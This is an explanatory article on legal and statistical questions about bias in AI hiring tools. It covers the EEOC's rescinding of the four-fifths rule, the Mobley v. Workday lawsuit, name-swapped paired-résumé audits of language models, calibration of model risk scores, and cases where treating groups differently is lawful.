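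The legal scholars Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The opinion also doesn't bind courts. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't change Title VII, private lawsuits or claims under state law.

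The EEOC nevertheless voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026, to rescind the selection standards in the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the agency also voted to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers, which it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Those data covered employees rather than applicants, so they couldn't have shown how a screening tool treated anyone, but they gave investigators an idea of where to look.

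Several states have moved the other way. Fourteen state attorneys general declared in September that disparate-impact liability remains valid under federal law and their states' laws, Mills reports. Since January, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Connecticut has not allowed employers since October to defend themselves by saying that a tool made the decision. The state's human rights commission may consider whether an employer tested for bias, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. So an employer that hires nationally still has good reason to calculate selection rates, and employers will probably keep using the four-fifths rule out of habit for some time.

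### Mobley v. Workday

People may know very little about an AI hiring tool's selection rates, as the largest lawsuit over such tools shows. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in February 2023, after employers that used its products rejected him more than 100 times. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening features discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its technology evaluates only qualifications.

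The court has so far ruled on who may sue and over what. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. In May 2025 she preliminarily certified a group of older applicants, so they could be notified and join. Lin reasoned that they shared an injury, losing the chance to compete on equal terms, so their different qualifications didn't matter at that stage. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). That figure counts applications rejected for any reason, not people rejected by AI.

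In June 2026 Lin let most of the newer claims proceed. One, described in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), alleges discrimination through "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in work history. Lin also held that California law can apply to applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly, without deciding whether it was true.

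In the latest filings, dated November 10, 2026, Workday opposed a nationwide class that could include millions of applicants and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened the overwhelming majority of these people. It says that each employer decides whether to turn the features on and that the employer's own recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

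If that is right, nobody can calculate a selection rate by age from those data, let alone an error rate. That gap in the evidence doesn't show that the tools are fair. Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned a feature on and nearly 500 that hadn't. This doesn't show that the tools are fair either, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A tool could halve older people's chances of an interview, from 4% to 2%, and nearly all of them would still report rejection or silence.

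A hearing on both motions is set for March 9, 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### Changing only the name

A paired test needs no records, because the tester creates the applicants. Economists first used it on human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent about 5,000 made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and assigned the names at random. Résumés with names common among white people got callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with names common among Black people. Because the names were randomly assigned, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

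Language models make the test much easier to run. A human recruiter would notice receiving the same résumé twice, but a model can score each copy in a separate conversation. The tester changes only the name, records both scores and repeats the comparison with other résumés and names, because a model can give the same résumé different scores on different runs.

In an influential early study, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that convert text into numbers and rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The bias was in the direction most people expected, with the models significantly favoring white-associated names in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in only 11%. These percentages are shares of statistical tests, so they don't mean that a white applicant beat a Black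 one 85% of the time.

Three studies from 2025 tested chat models and found more complicated results. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues) asked models to score résumés one at a time. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado) asked them to choose between a man and a woman. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks) asked them whom to interview and added details about real companies.

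| Study | Models | Size or setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs | Higher scores for women, lower for Black men; 1 to 3 points' difference in the probability of being hired |
| Rozado | 22 | 30,800 choices in 70 professions | Chose the woman 56.9% of the time |
| Karvonen and Marks | Several, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Company descriptions and selective hiring | Interview rates up to 12% higher for Black than white and for female than male candidates |

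The results fairly consistently show that these chat models favored women, but the findings on race are mixed. Developers have since replaced most of the models, so the numbers are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The methods and the reasons the results differ are more useful today than the numbers.

### Why the results point in different directions

The studies reached opposite results partly because they tested different kinds of software. A model that ranks résumés by similarity picks up whatever associations between names and jobs its training text contains. Developers train chat models further, partly to prevent offensive or prejudiced answers, and that training may overcorrect. This could plausibly explain the reversal, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of the further training.

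The results also depend on how the question is asked. When Rozado had models rate résumés separately instead of choosing between two, the advantage for women became negligible. In a forced choice, a model that always scores the woman 8.01 and the man 8.00 would pick the woman every time, even though the gap is trivial. Most of the models also tended to pick whichever candidate came first, so a tester who always listed the man first would have found much less favoritism toward women, or even favoritism toward men.

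Realistic details can change the result too. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions to avoid bias worked in simple prompts but failed when the prompt also included a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the top 10%. A vendor that tests only a bare prompt may therefore miss bias that appears when customers use the tool.

The size of the gap also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in each group, and the favored group's average is a twentieth of a standard deviation higher. If the employer selects everyone who scores above the other group's average, it selects 52% of the favored group and 50% of the other. If it raises the cutoff to select only the top 5% of the other group, it selects 5.5% of the favored group. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to half a point, but the other group's selection rate falls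 from 96% of the favored group's to 90%.

Averaging scores across race or sex can hide bias because opposite effects cancel out. An and colleagues found lower scores for Black men but higher scores for women. A test that used only male names would therefore show more bias against Black candidates than one that used mostly female names.

Some of these gaps would fail the four-fifths rule and others would pass. Rozado's models chose the man 43.1% of the time and the woman 56.9%, a ratio of 76%, which fails. The largest gap in An and colleagues' range is 3 points, which at a selection rate of 40% gives a passing ratio of 92.5%. But even when a gap passes, a paired test that changes only the name shows that the name caused it, which selection rates alone cannot do. If courts come to require evidence of intentional discrimination, as the Office of Legal Counsel wants, plaintiffs may find paired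 tests more useful than ratios.

### What a paired test leaves out

A résumé can reveal a person's group through details other than the name. Karvonen and Marks found that models also inferred race from the college a candidate had attended, and that their written reasoning showed no sign of the resulting bias. If a model marks down graduates of historically Black colleges, a tester who changes only the name will miss it, because the model penalizes both copies equally. The same problem applies to the disability claim against Workday. If software penalizes a two-year gap in someone's work history, it penalizes both copies of the résumé.

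Testers can also change the college, but then they have to decide which details reflect the applicant's group and which are qualifications. A degree in engineering is clearly a qualification. Captaining a women's soccer team reveals the applicant's sex, but it may also be evidence of leadership, in which case removing it from one copy makes that copy weaker.

A tool can treat both applicants in each pair alike and still be worthless. One that ignored the résumé and scored everyone at random would pass any paired test with enough repetitions, and so would one that rejected everyone who mentioned a hobby. Paired tests don't measure whether a tool finds people who can do the job, so a buyer also needs evidence of accuracy, which requires the missing outcomes.

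### Are language models' risk estimates calibrated?

In other settings, researchers can check language models against known outcomes. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, turned US census records into short descriptions and asked 17 models questions such as whether the person earned more than $50,000. They used the probability a model gave to each answer as the model's score. The scores contained a good deal of information about who had the outcome but were widely miscalibrated. Models trained to follow instructions were generally overconfident.

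A score that is miscalibrated overall must be miscalibrated in at least one group, because a score calibrated in every group would be calibrated overall. The effect can differ between groups even when the model makes the same mistake about everybody. If the hypothetical lender's model became overconfident and changed every 0.8 to 0.95 and every 0.2 to 0.05, the average score would be 0.59 in group A, where the true default rate is 0.56, and 0.32 in group B, where it is 0.38. The lender would overestimate group A's risk and underestimate group B's, even though a paired test would show that the model ignores group membership.

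Lenders could offset some errors of this kind by using separate thresholds for different groups, though this carries legal risk. Employers have less freedom because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. They would have to recalibrate the model itself without using those characteristics to adjust anyone's score.

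### When different treatment is correct

A paired test assumes the tool should treat both applicants alike, which isn't always true. A synagogue may require its rabbi to be Jewish. A speech-analysis tool that scores a deaf applicant by the same standard as everyone else may deny them an accommodation the law requires.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can identify when group differences matter. They gave ten models about 16,000 questions, only some of which call for distinguishing between groups. They found that common methods of reducing bias can worsen performance on this test, presumably because a model that has learned to ignore group membership also ignores it when it is relevant.

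Physical tests are the clearest example in hiring. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14, and in 2016 a federal appeals court held that such standards are lawful if they are equally demanding for each sex. A tool that applied the FBI's standards would pass a woman who did 20 push-ups and fail a man who did the same, which would count as bias against men in a paired test.
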